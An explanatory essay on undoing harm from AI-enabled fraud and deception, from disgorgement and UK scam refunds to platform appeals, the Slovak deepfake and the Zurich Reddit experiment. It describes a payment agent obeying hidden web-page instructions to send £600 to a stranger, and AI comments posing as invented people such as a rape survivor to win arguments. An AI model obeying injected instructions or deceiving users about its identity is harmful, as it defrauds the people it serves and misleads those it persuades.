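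A better objection is that each reversal encourages demands for another. Once a network has returned one group's money, other victims can ask why it won't return theirs, and governments can ask it to seize money for their own reasons. Ethereum's later history gives this only limited support. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* reports a poll, taken about three years after the fork, on how much ether would have to be at stake to justify another intervention. Of almost 14,600 respondents, 63% said that intervention was never acceptable. The respondents chose to take part and risked no money by answering, but most had clearly not come to regard reversals as normal.

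The worry is better founded on some other blockchains. *Defining DLT Immutability* (2025) quotes a person who runs nodes as saying that some blockchains change balances and "don't even communicate that they are changing state." Another interviewee said that validators who objected to such changes had ended up needing lawyers. A few interviews cannot show how common this is, but users lose much of their protection when a network makes changes secretly and objectors stay quiet.

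The risk of precedent is therefore a reason to limit reversals and publish the conditions beforehand, not to leave every theft in place. Elem and Talmon recommend settling the criteria before an incident, much as the Venice Commission recommends for annulling elections. Emergency powers can also be temporary. The operators of StakeWise, a financial service on Ethereum, used one to recover $20.7 million in November 2025, then started a vote to give it up.

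Even good rules would be harder to apply when AI had deceived the victim. In the DAO and Cetus cases, the ledger showed which accounts held the stolen money and how it had got there. If a deepfake of a finance director persuades an employee to send coins to a stranger, the ledger shows a correctly signed payment like any other. Validators could still freeze the money if they heard about the fraud in time, but before returning it they would have to decide whether the employee was telling the truth.

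## Taking back the gains and paying the victims

Binance could repay its customers because it had billions of dollars of its own. A shareholder who sold in a panic over a fake video has no such company to cover the loss. If the exchange doesn't cancel the sale, the shareholder can only hope for money from the manipulator or from someone else the law requires to pay.

The manipulator's profit is often much smaller than the victims' losses. Suppose a deepfake of a chief executive pushes a company's shares down from $40. Frightened holders sell 500,000 shares at an average of $34, and the price returns to $40 once the company exposes the fake. The sellers have lost $3 million. The forger, who bought 10,000 of those shares at $31, has made $90,000. Disgorging the whole profit would cover 3% of the losses, because almost all the cheap shares went to buyers who had nothing to do with the video.

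### Navinder Sarao's profits

Sarao, the London trader whom US authorities charged over the flash crash of 2010, traded S&P 500 futures. His method, called spoofing, was to place very large sell orders slightly above the market price, intending to cancel them. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, and he profited from the fall. A custom program, which did not use AI, kept moving his large orders so that nobody could accept them.

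In 2016, Sarao settled a civil case brought by the CFTC, agreeing to disgorge $12.9 million and pay a penalty of $25.7 million, twice his unlawful profit. The penalty was the deterrent, but he had already lost much of his fortune to other people's fraudulent investment schemes, so the order was worth less than its face value.

The CFTC put his profit on the day of the flash crash at about $879,000. His spoofing was at most one cause of the crash, and economists still dispute how much it mattered. Even if he had caused the whole crash, his profit would have covered little more than 1% of the roughly $64 million that sellers of exchange-traded funds lost on the trades the exchanges let stand.

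### Sripetch: profit without a proven loss

A manipulator may also profit when nobody can prove a loss. For example, a buyer who overpaid because of a false rumour may later have sold at an even higher price. American appeals courts disagreed about whether the SEC could demand disgorgement in such cases, until the US Supreme Court ruled in the SEC's favour in *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026).

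Ongkaruck Sripetch had run frauds involving at least 20 companies with very cheap shares. In some of them, he and his partners acquired shares, promoted the company, and sold after the price rose. AI use was not an issue in the case. Sripetch accepted that a court could order disgorgement, but when the SEC asked for more than $4.1 million, he argued that it had no evidence that investors had lost money, and that without losses there were no victims.

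His argument relied on *Liu v. SEC*, a 2020 decision in which the Supreme Court limited disgorgement in two ways. The SEC could take only a wrongdoer's net profits, after legitimate expenses, and it had to obtain the money for victims. Before the decision, the SEC had often sent the money to the US Treasury and had sometimes demanded more than the defendant had gained.

On 4 June 2026, the court unanimously rejected Sripetch's argument. It held that a person can be a victim because someone interfered with their legal rights, even without losing money. One older case it cited involved the owner of the only entrance to a Kentucky cave, who sold tours that passed under his neighbour's land. The neighbour could not have reached that part of the cave and so lost no business, but he still received a share of the profits.

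Sripetch also pointed out that *Liu* had described disgorgement as restoring the status quo. The court replied that when a fraud enriches the wrongdoer without making the victim poorer, restoring the status quo could mean either putting the wrongdoer back where he started or letting him keep the profit because the victim's finances have not changed. Courts have traditionally taken the profit away.

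The ruling is useful against AI-enabled market manipulation because the regulator can often trace a manipulator's trades more easily than it can show what thousands of other people would have done without the manipulation. But the regulator must still connect the profit to the violation. If a forger already owned shares that were rising on good news, the regulator can take only the extra gain that the fake produced.

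It remains uncertain where the money must go. The law firm Katten notes in *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement* that the court did not decide whether a statute passed after *Liu* frees the SEC from having to obtain disgorgement for victims, or what happens when paying investors is impracticable. Justice Clarence Thomas argued separately that Congress may have turned disgorgement into a remedy that entitles the defendant to a jury trial, which would make it slower and less certain.

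### Victim funds and private suits

When the SEC does pay investors, it usually sets up a fund. An administrator works out a formula for losses, advertises for claims, checks trading records and divides the money. Since 2002, the SEC has been able to put penalties as well as disgorged profits into a "Fair Fund" for investors. Penalties can compensate them when the manipulator made no profit, as with a prankster who releases a fake video and never trades.

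Regulators can use penalties to compensate investors harmed by a falsehood, as they did in a case that did not involve AI. In August 2018, Elon Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to buy out Tesla's shareholders at $420 a share. Tesla's share price jumped, then fell as it became clear that he had no firm deal. Musk and Tesla each paid a $20 million penalty to settle with the SEC, without admitting wrongdoing. In 2023, the fund created from those penalties paid about $41.5 million to some 3,350 investors, roughly half of their calculated losses.

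Other investors sued Musk for damages. The judge ruled before the trial that the tweets were untrue and that Musk had been reckless about their accuracy. But the plaintiffs also had to prove, among other things, that the falsehood mattered to investors and caused their losses. The jury found Musk not liable, so they received nothing from the suit.

The main American rule on securities fraud requires a private plaintiff to show a false or misleading statement about something important, an intention to deceive or serious recklessness, reliance on the statement, and a resulting loss. Courts usually make reliance easier to prove by presuming that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, including false statements. They therefore treat someone who trusted the price as having relied on the false statement, even without having read it. The defendant can rebut this presumption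 by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

Proving that a lie caused a loss is harder. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that buying a share at a price inflated by a lie is not in itself a loss, because the buyer might sell before the truth comes out. The price may also fall for reasons unrelated to the lie, such as a recession or a failed product. Without a causation rule, the person who told the lie would have to compensate investors for those losses too.

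Suppose the price falls from $40 to $31, a holder sells at $31 because of the deepfake, and the price later recovers only to $36. If the company also lost a major contract that day, and that news alone would have taken the price to $36, the fake caused only $5 of the fall, though the seller would like to claim the full $9 a share. Economists try to separate the two effects by comparing the share with similar ones and looking at how its price moved when each piece of news arrived. This works best when the news arrived hours apart. If a deepfake and a real profit warning appear in the same minute, economists may not be able to produce a reliable figure.

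Investors have a better chance than a defeated candidate of proving what effect a deepfake had, because they can use price data. Stock markets record prices second by second, and the price change after a false story is corrected gives a second measure of its effect. In an election, people vote once and in secret, usually before any correction.

Even a successful claim is worth little against an anonymous forger with no money. Suing over a loss of a few hundred dollars is also expensive, so investors generally sue as a group. A regulator's fund spares them the cost of proving the case, but the regulator must first find a defendant who can pay.

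### Michael Smith and the streaming pool

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, took small amounts from a very large number of people. From 2017 to 2024, he used automated accounts on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music to play songs he controlled, and collected the royalties. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), he bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from a co-conspirator, and his bots played them billions of times.

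AI produced the music, and ordinary software was enough to play it. Smith needed so many songs because a few tracks with billions of plays would have attracted attention. "We need to get a TON of songs fast," he wrote in a 2018 email quoted in Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). In 2017 he had calculated that 661,440 plays a day, at half a cent each, would earn him $1,207,128 a year.

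Each streaming service shares its revenue among rights holders every month, so money that goes to a fraudster leaves less for everyone else, as Cooke (2026) explains in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*. The payment per play is therefore not fixed. Suppose a service has $1 million to share and its users play 100 million songs. Each play earns one cent, and a singer with a million plays gets $10,000. If bots add 25 million plays, the same $1 million is split across 125 million plays, so each play earns 0.8 cents and the singer gets $8,000.

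| | Without bots | With bots |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty pool | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Honest plays | 100 million | 100 million |
| Fake plays | none | 25 million |
| Payment per play | 1 cent | 0.8 cents |
| Singer with 1 million plays | $10,000 | $8,000 |
| All honest artists | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| Fraudster | nothing | $200,000 |

The singer has lost $2,000 although she has as many listeners as before. Every other honest artist also loses 20%, the fake plays' share of all plays, and the honest artists' combined loss equals the fraudster's gain. In practice, the bot accounts also pay subscription fees, which return a little money to the pool. Smith kept these fees low by signing up for family plans.

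His real share of the pools was much smaller. If the services paid out $10 billion a year in royalties, the $1.2 million he planned to earn would have cost an artist earning $10,000 a year about $1.20. Novaknown reports that his lawyers called the losses "a drop in an ocean", and they had some basis for saying so. But that only describes how he spread the harm among artists. Judge John Koeltl answered that "the victims are the artists."

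On 19 March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The charge carried up to five years in prison, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. Prosecutors wanted nearly four years, and Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months on 6 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Smith also had to forfeit $8,091,843.64, the whole amount he had collected.

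Forfeiture is the criminal courts' counterpart to disgorgement, and the money goes to the government. Restitution is a separate order to pay victims. *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (Cowen, 2026) lists the prison term, the forfeiture and two years of supervised release, but no restitution, and there is no sign that any artist has been repaid. Smith told the court that he hoped to work in audio production after prison to pay back the $8 million, which suggests that the government had not recovered all of it.

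American judges often order both forfeiture and restitution. In an unrelated case about hacked accounts on a betting website, the US Department of Justice reported that a man named Austad had to forfeit $463,684.48 and pay $1,327,061 in restitution. The restitution is larger because it reflects what the victims lost, not only what he gained. People whose accounts were hacked are easy to identify. Federal law lets a judge skip restitution for fraud when there are so many victims that it is impracticable, and Smith's victims included almost everyone who earned streaming royalties over seven years.

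Repaying the victims would not require finding each of them. The Justice Department has the power to pass forfeited money on to victims, and the streaming services could add it to a later month's royalty pool. This would repay artists imprecisely, since one who was popular in 2019 may have few listeners now. With good records, the services could instead remove the bots' plays from the old totals and recalculate each month's payments. For many artists, the payment would be smaller than the cost of sending it, but record companies and distributors already combine small sums into regular payments.

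Withholding the money would have been simpler still. A distributor flagged one of Smith's songs as suspicious in March 2018. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays songwriters for streams in the United States, later noticed irregularities and held back his payments, but other companies kept paying him. A service can hold suspicious royalties for a few months, much as validators froze the stolen Cetus funds, and then return them to the pool without a trial. It would also need to offer a quick appeal, because an honest band's streams can look suspicious if it suddenly becomes popular or a stranger aims bots at its songs.

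### Britain makes the banks pay

Smith's case had a known defendant with traceable income, but someone who sends money to a scammer usually can't identify the scammer or trace the money. A woman might receive a call in her son's cloned voice saying he has been arrested and needs £10,000. By the time she reaches her son, the money has passed through several accounts. Because she made the transfer herself, her bank could traditionally say it had only followed her instructions.

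Since 7 October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of such scams, known as authorised push payment fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made the rules, and the Bank of England made matching ones for a system used for large transfers. Both sets of rules cover consumers, very small businesses and small charities that transfer money between British accounts.

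A victim can recover up to £85,000 per claim. The bank must normally pay within five business days, though it can pause that period to investigate and take up to 35 business days in all. It may deduct an excess of up to £100, except from customers whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. The bank that sent the money and the one that received it each pay half the reimbursement. If the mother's bank deducts the full excess, she gets £9,900, and each bank pays £4,950. On a loss of £100,000, she would get at most £85,000 under the rules and would have to seek the rest elsewhere.

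Banks can refuse claims from people who took part in the fraud, or who waited more than 13 months after the last payment to claim. They can also refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning from the bank. The bank has to prove gross negligence, and it cannot use this exception against a customer whose vulnerability contributed to the loss. The rules do not cover cash, cheques, card payments, transfers abroad or ordinary disputes with a trader who delivered poor work. They also do not cover someone who moves money to their own cryptocurrency account and is tricked into sending it on from there, because the bank transfer went where the customer intended.

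The scheme suits deepfake scams because the victim has to show that someone deceived her into paying, but not who did it or how they made the voice. The payment record identifies both banks, and both can pay. The equal split also gives the receiving bank a reason to look for "mule" accounts, which criminals use to collect and move stolen money. Previously that bank had little to lose, although often only it could have noticed that a new account had received £10,000 and been emptied within minutes.

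The PSR reported that firms returned about £112 million in the first nine months, or 88% of the money lost in the cases the rules covered. In 2023, under a mostly voluntary system, victims recovered about 62% of their losses, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade body. The improvement is substantial, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier one includes payments that the new rules would exclude. How much victims recover also depends less on which bank they use.

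Some of the largest deepfake frauds fall outside the scheme. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent about HK$200 million (£20 million) to fraudsters after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. The British rules would not have helped even if they had been in force, because Arup was far too large to qualify and the payments were not between British accounts. The cap would also have limited reimbursement to less than 0.5% of the loss.

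### When the deceived party is an AI agent

Some people now let AI agents shop or pay bills for them, but the reimbursement rules have no provision for a scammer fooling the agent. The rules define a scam as deceiving the consumer. If the agent passes on a forged plumber's invoice and the customer approves the £600 payment, she has been deceived, and the rules should apply as usual.

Suppose instead that the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends £600 to a stranger while the customer sleeps. Nobody deceived her, because she knew nothing about it. She could argue that the scammer deceived her through her agent, but the definition was written with a human payer in mind. Or she could say that she never authorised the payment. Separate, older rules require banks to refund unauthorised payments, generally by the end of the next business day.

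Her bank would reply that she had authorised the agent to pay on her behalf. Whether she had might depend on the instructions she gave it. An instruction to pay one named plumber up to £600 does not authorise a payment to a stranger, whereas general permission to "deal with my bills" comes closer to doing so. If she gave the agent her banking password, the bank might call that gross negligence. The sensible reform would be to treat the deception of a properly authorised agent like the deception of its user, since the money moves through the same banks to the same criminals. If the agent pays by card, as many online purchases require, she would have to rely on the card company's rules instead.

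### Does a guarantee make people careless?

One worry about refunding scam victims is moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the loss. A customer who expects a refund might ignore a warning that would otherwise have stopped her. Banks would pass the cost of refunds on to all their customers, and scammers might find Britain more attractive if its residents became easier to fool.

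The available figures give this only weak support. UK Finance reported that losses to these scams were about 12% higher in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but the number of cases was about 8% lower. If people had become less careful in general, the number of cases should have risen. The average loss rose by more than a fifth, which could mean that people took less care over large payments, or that banks became better at blocking small ones. People who lost less than £100 may also have stopped reporting scams, because the excess could leave them with no refund. Britain introduced the rules everywhere at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

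TSB, a British bank, began promising its customers refunds in 2019, years before the law required it, and argued that the promise had not made them less careful. The bank was defending its own policy, but it also stood to lose money if it was wrong. Its experience fits the way these scams work, because a mother who believes her son is in a police cell is not thinking about whether her bank will refund her.

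Customers' carelessness also matters less when taking care would not have prevented the loss. If a cloned voice fools a parent, making her bear the loss won't teach her to recognise the next one. Banks can compare her payment with millions of others, delay it and investigate the receiving account. They were careless too when customers bore most of the losses. The objection about carelessness is strongest for investment scams, where people may make several payments over months and dismiss repeated warnings because the promised returns are so high. The exception for gross negligence addresses those cases, but banks have rarely rejected claims on that ground. A larger excess for people who override a specific warning might work better than refusing to reimburse them at all.

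### What money cannot repair

Reimbursement returns the money that left the account, but it does not make up for a house purchase that collapsed while the buyer waited for the refund, or for the shame that stops some victims from telling their families. A parent who has heard a convincing imitation of her son's voice may also hesitate when he really needs help.

A singer pushed out of a chart by fake plays may have missed a record contract or a festival booking. The royalty calculation shows she is owed $2,000, but nobody can say whether she would have got either. Courts sometimes award damages for a lost chance, but they need some basis for estimating how good the chance was.

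Payment works even less well for elections. A losing candidate could recover the cost of the campaign from someone who spread a deepfake, but the winner would remain in office, voting on laws that affect people who received nothing. Paying every voter would not help either, because money can't restore the say they lost in who governs them. If payment were the only consequence, a rich enough manipulator could decide that the seat was worth the money.

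## What platforms can undo: removal, restoration and notice

A deepfake advertisement may keep running after a customer it deceived gets a refund. The platform can take the advertisement down without a court order because it controls the records. It can also restore posts it removed by mistake, lift bans, and correct ratings and vote counts. It cannot change what people have already seen or what they did as a result.

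Suppose a blender has 40 honest reviews averaging three stars, and its seller adds 60 five-star reviews written by AI. The average rises to 4.2. If the shopping site deletes the fakes, the average returns to 3.0, and no honest reviewer loses anything. Few removals restore the earlier state so fully. Even here, customers who bought the blender because of the 4.2 rating still own it, and correcting the average doesn't help them unless they can also get a refund.

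Rankings are harder to correct than ratings. Suppose 10,000 fake accounts like a video, so the platform recommends it to a million people, and 50,000 of them like it too. Deleting the fake likes leaves 50,000 genuine ones that the video received only because of the fakes. To give the video the ranking it would have had without the fake likes, the platform would also have to discount the likes of people who did nothing wrong.

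Platforms also remove content they should have kept, sometimes because a manipulator has used automated accounts to flood the platform with complaints. Restoring a post brings back its text and old comments but not the readers it would have had while it was down, which matters a great deal if an election was held in the meantime.

### Challenging a platform's decision in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) lets users in the European Union contest a platform's decision to remove their posts. For example, if a council candidate in Ghent posts a genuine video of a rival taking cash and the platform removes it as a deepfake, the candidate can contest the removal.

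1. Under Article 17, the platform must give her a statement of reasons. It has to set out the facts, the law or house rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools, and how she can object.
2. Under Article 20, she has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the answer, so software alone cannot reject her.
3. Under Article 21, she can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. It should normally rule within 90 days, but it cannot force the platform to comply.
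4. Under Article 54, she can seek compensation for any loss that the platform caused by breaching its duties under the DSA.

The last step is the hardest. An honest mistake about one video may not breach the DSA. If she claims that she lost the council seat because of the removal, she also has to prove how people would have voted if the video had stayed up, as any losing candidate would.

Someone who reports a deepfake can also use the complaint and settlement procedures if the platform decides to leave it up. People who only watched the video can report it, but the DSA does not generally require the platform to tell them afterwards that it was fake. By contrast, Article 32 requires an online marketplace that learns it has carried an illegal product to inform the people who bought it in the previous six months, if it has their contact details, and tell them how to seek redress. Large video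 platforms keep records of who watched what, so a similar duty for proven deepfakes looks feasible.

### How often appeals succeed

Platforms often reverse moderation decisions when users complain. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions through internal complaints, and platforms reversed about 30% of them, according to European Commission figures reported in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026).

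The independent bodies are stricter with the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, mostly on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Its staff saw the disputed material in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. They overturned 63% of decisions to leave content up, 52% of decisions to remove it, and about 35% of account suspensions, though the last figure is based on fewer than 150 cases.

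None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation in general, because people tend to appeal when they think they have a good case. In the other 7,378 cases, 72% of the total, the platform never supplied the material, so the Appeals Centre ruled for the user by default. If those count as reversals, users won 88% of the time, but that figure reflects the platforms' cooperation more than their judgment. Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute* points out that the Appeals Centre started with a grant from the trust behind the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funded. The results show no obvious favouritism towards Meta, however, as the Appeals Centre overturned Instagram's decisions to leave content up more often (71%) than TikTok's (63%) or YouTube's (53%).

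Platforms may not act on a successful appeal. In March 2026, a media charity complained about a TikTok video that used AI to make a real newsreader appear to say false things about the war in Ukraine. Appeals Centre Europe found that the video broke TikTok's rules on AI-generated content, but it was still online in mid-April. Three campaign groups obtained rulings on more than 1,000 posts, mostly hate speech, and the Centre knew of only a handful of rulings that the platforms had carried out.

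The procedure has other weaknesses as a remedy for manipulation. Decisions took 65 days on average, longer than most election campaigns. The Appeals Centre asks whether a platform followed its own policies, so a false video that those policies allow will stay up. This may help explain why it overturned only 31% of decisions to leave up alleged misinformation, compared with 70% for alleged hate speech. The Centre also does not handle disputes under platforms' impersonation policies, which would cover some deepfakes of real people.

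### The Slovak recording

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording began to spread on Facebook. In it, voices that sounded like Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist, discussed how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Šimečka and Tódová immediately said it was fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that it was AI-generated.

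The timing left them little chance to answer, because Slovakia has a 48-hour silence before an election, when politicians and the media are supposed to stop campaigning. Meta's policy on manipulated media didn't help either, because it covered videos that made people appear to say things they hadn't said, but not audio on its own. An appeal decided under that policy would have failed, however quickly it was heard.

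Removal also prevents only future views. If a clip reaches 80% of its eventual audience on the first day, taking it down that night prevents at most 20% of the exposure. Copies that people have saved or forwarded privately remain.

Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, came second with 18.0% of the vote, behind Robert Fico's Smer with 22.9%. The evidence is poor for some commentators' claim that this was the first election swung by a deepfake. Smer led by about 148,000 votes. To create that gap by moving people directly from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, the recording would have had to switch about 2.5% of everyone who voted. There is no reliable count of how many people heard it, but if a fifth of voters did, it would have had to switch one in eight of them, twice the rate in the Polish chatbot experiment.

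The gap between the exit polls, which put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and the final count points to faulty polling rather than to the recording. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, and the recording had been circulating for two days by then, so the polls would already have reflected any effect it had. Smer's first place also did not settle who would govern, since it needed two other parties to form a majority. The recording may have changed some votes, but the result was not overturned.

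### What Facebook and Twitter told their users

If removal comes too late, a platform can still tell people what they saw. The best-known attempts followed the 2016 US presidential election, during which employees of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company, posed as Americans on social media. They wrote their posts without generative AI.

Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen the agency's material. In November 2017 it announced a page where users could check whether they had liked or followed any of the agency's Facebook pages or Instagram accounts. The page did not cover people who had only seen a post because a friend shared it, who were probably the great majority. Users also had to visit the page themselves, and those who did not know they had followed a Russian account had little reason to do so.

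Twitter contacted people directly. In January 2018 it said it would email 677,775 people in the United States who had followed one of the accounts, or had liked or retweeted its posts, during the election period. It later raised the number to about 1.4 million. Twitter, too, left out people who had only read the posts. Recipients learned that a foreign operation had reached them, but the email did not identify the accounts or tweets. Twitter had already suspended the accounts, so recipients could not go back to the posts to work out which of their opinions they might want to reconsider.

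Both companies notified users more than a year after the vote. The notices came too late to help anyone decide how to vote, though they could still satisfy people's right to know.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

A more recent case shows that a detailed notice can still leave much undone. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these debates, although the forum bans undisclosed AI.

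*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft, describes how they randomly assigned each new post to one of three kinds of reply. For the first, the AI saw only the post. For the second, another AI system also read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o they had trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, an AI judge picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted it, typically after about 15 minutes.

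To get the profiles, the researchers falsely told the AI that the users had consented, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 archived comments and found that 43% claimed a personal, social or professional identity.

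### Disputed results

The researchers had commented on 1,061 posts and analysed 478, excluding posts that were later deleted. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, replies based only on the post 17%, and replies in the forum's own style 9%. Ordinary human replies earned one 3% of the time. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the study, therefore made no clear difference.

More than half the posts are missing from that analysis, which could exaggerate the AI's success if people who were not persuaded were more likely to delete their posts. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta and deletions were spread evenly, the three rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%. These are still above the human figure, though the comparison is fair only if that figure includes deleted posts. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, but it includes more comments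 than the draft does.

*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that the researchers did not control for how the forum's reward system works, or for bots and trolls, so some of the users the AI persuaded may themselves have been AI. A delta is also a polite public gesture, and no one later asked whether the new opinion had lasted. The study is decent evidence that AI can win arguments under a false identity in a real forum, but weak evidence of how many minds it changed.

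### How the users found out

The researchers told the forum's volunteer moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university and waited for its answer before telling users, so people who had confided in a fictitious trauma counsellor did not learn this until 26 April, 40 days after the moderators were told.

The notice was unusually good. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) explained the design, quoted one of the fake life stories, gave contact details for complaints and listed the 13 accounts still active. The moderators locked the AI's comments but left them up for the time being, "because you have a right to know." Users could therefore look up their conversations and see what had persuaded them.

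Reddit banned the accounts and removed their comments, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Immediate deletion is the right response to a scam link, but here it removed the evidence users needed to reconsider their views. Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments, which solves most of the problem. Jaidka and Ahmed used this archive for their study.

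The notice was also a public post, so a person who had left the forum in January might never have seen it. Private messages would have reached more of the people affected. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), which describes a different experiment, rejected private messages as unviable because Reddit users see so much that they would not remember the encounter. That is reasonable for a study in which accounts handed out small awards, but someone who publicly changed their mind after reading about a rape is more likely to remember.

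### What happened to the researchers

The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team later switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. At first it defended publication, telling the moderators that suppressing the study was "not proportionate to the importance of the insights."

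Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers then apologised, dropped their plan to publish and permanently stopped using the data. Reddit itself had caught only 21 of the 34 accounts, and the other 13 were still active when the researchers came forward (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). It has since worked harder to verify that users are human (Marketplace, 2025, *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns*).

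Giving up publication resembles disgorgement, since a paper was what the researchers stood to gain. The moderators wanted it to discourage other researchers. Unlike confiscating money, though, it means other scientists will probably never be able to check the findings, as The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) observes. It also gave the victims nothing directly, though the forum's members did get an apology and an explanation.

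### Do people stop believing a fake once they know?

A notice can repair a mistaken belief only if people act on it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 673 people in all. In the second, participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a real video of an actor, others saw a deepfake, and a control group saw a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession. Some participants first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, and others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist. Everyone then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes).

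| What participants saw | Average guilt rating |
|---|---|
| Confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 |
| Real video, wrongly flagged as a deepfake | 1.29 |

The specific warning removed about 63% of the deepfake's effect, though this estimate is rough because each of these groups had only 34 to 48 people. Even participants who believed the warning tended to rely on the confession. Some may have treated the scenario as a story in which the official could be guilty even if the video was fake, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that their framing of the task may explain part of the result.

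*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a larger sample. In the first experiment, 1,250 people in Britain read about a hit-and-run accident, and most of them watched a deepfake witness blame a politician. A warning that the video was probably fake reduced belief in his guilt, but people who read the warning still thought him guiltier than people who never saw the video. In one version, the researchers gave the witness an Indian accent, expecting British viewers to trust her less and the warning to work better, but viewers trusted her more and the warning worked no better.

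In both studies, the warning came before the video. A platform that discovers a fake afterwards faces a harder task, because viewers have already formed an opinion. Psychologists have long known that false information keeps influencing people after a clear correction, which they call the continued influence effect. Spearing and colleagues describe a more hopeful result from an earlier study of a misleading article written by AI. A general caution that AI makes mistakes did not reduce the article's influence, but the caution combined with a later correction eliminated it. That study tested only text, and a filmed confession may be harder to forget.

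What a notice should correct also depends on the deception. Once listeners know the Slovak recording is fake, they have no reason to believe the factual claim in it. Many of the Zurich comments were ordinary arguments about schools or housing, and learning who wrote them doesn't make those arguments any better or worse. A user who gave a delta to a sound argument therefore has no reason to withdraw it, but a user who gave one to a survivor's testimony needs to be told that the survivor does not exist, because that is a reason to withdraw it.

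### Whether notices do harm

A notice may reinforce a falsehood by repeating it. People tend to judge a statement as truer when they have encountered it before, and *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) points out that viewers may remember a video but forget being told it was fake. The paper adds that seeing a fake again can also help people learn its flaws, and that little research exists on which effect is stronger.

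Platforms have good reason to send notices privately, and only to people whose accounts were shown the fake, because a public announcement introduces the claim to people who haven't heard it. It also helps if the notice opens with what is true and leaves the clip out, with a link to an archive for anyone who wants to check. Twitter's email was so vague that it neither repeated the falsehood nor corrected it.

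The experiments give more support to the other worry, that notices make people distrust everything. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, the general reminder about deepfakes lowered belief in the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49. Platforms should therefore avoid broad messages telling users to beware of AI. A correct notice about one identified video does not raise the same suspicion of every other video.

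Trust can also fall because people learn something true. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether r/changemyview can serve its purpose if members no longer trust that they are talking to people. The question is fair, but the bots had been there for four months by the time the moderators wrote their post, so keeping quiet would have preserved trust that was no longer warranted.

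### Repair, or only an end to the spread

A platform can repair harm to its own records, such as a false rating or a wrongful ban, and it comes closest to a full repair when it acts before anyone has relied on those records. Deleting a deepfake and banning the accounts that spread it protect only people who have not yet seen it. For those who have, the only remedy a platform can offer is a notice, which repairs at most part of the damage.

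How much a correction can undo depends mostly on when it arrives. A shopper who learns within a week that a blender's reviews were fake can return it. In Slovakia, Facebook could in principle have sent a message on Friday, before the polls opened on Saturday morning, to everyone who had played the recording. Even if that message had removed only 60% of the recording's effect, it would have been more useful than a perfect correction in November, after the election.

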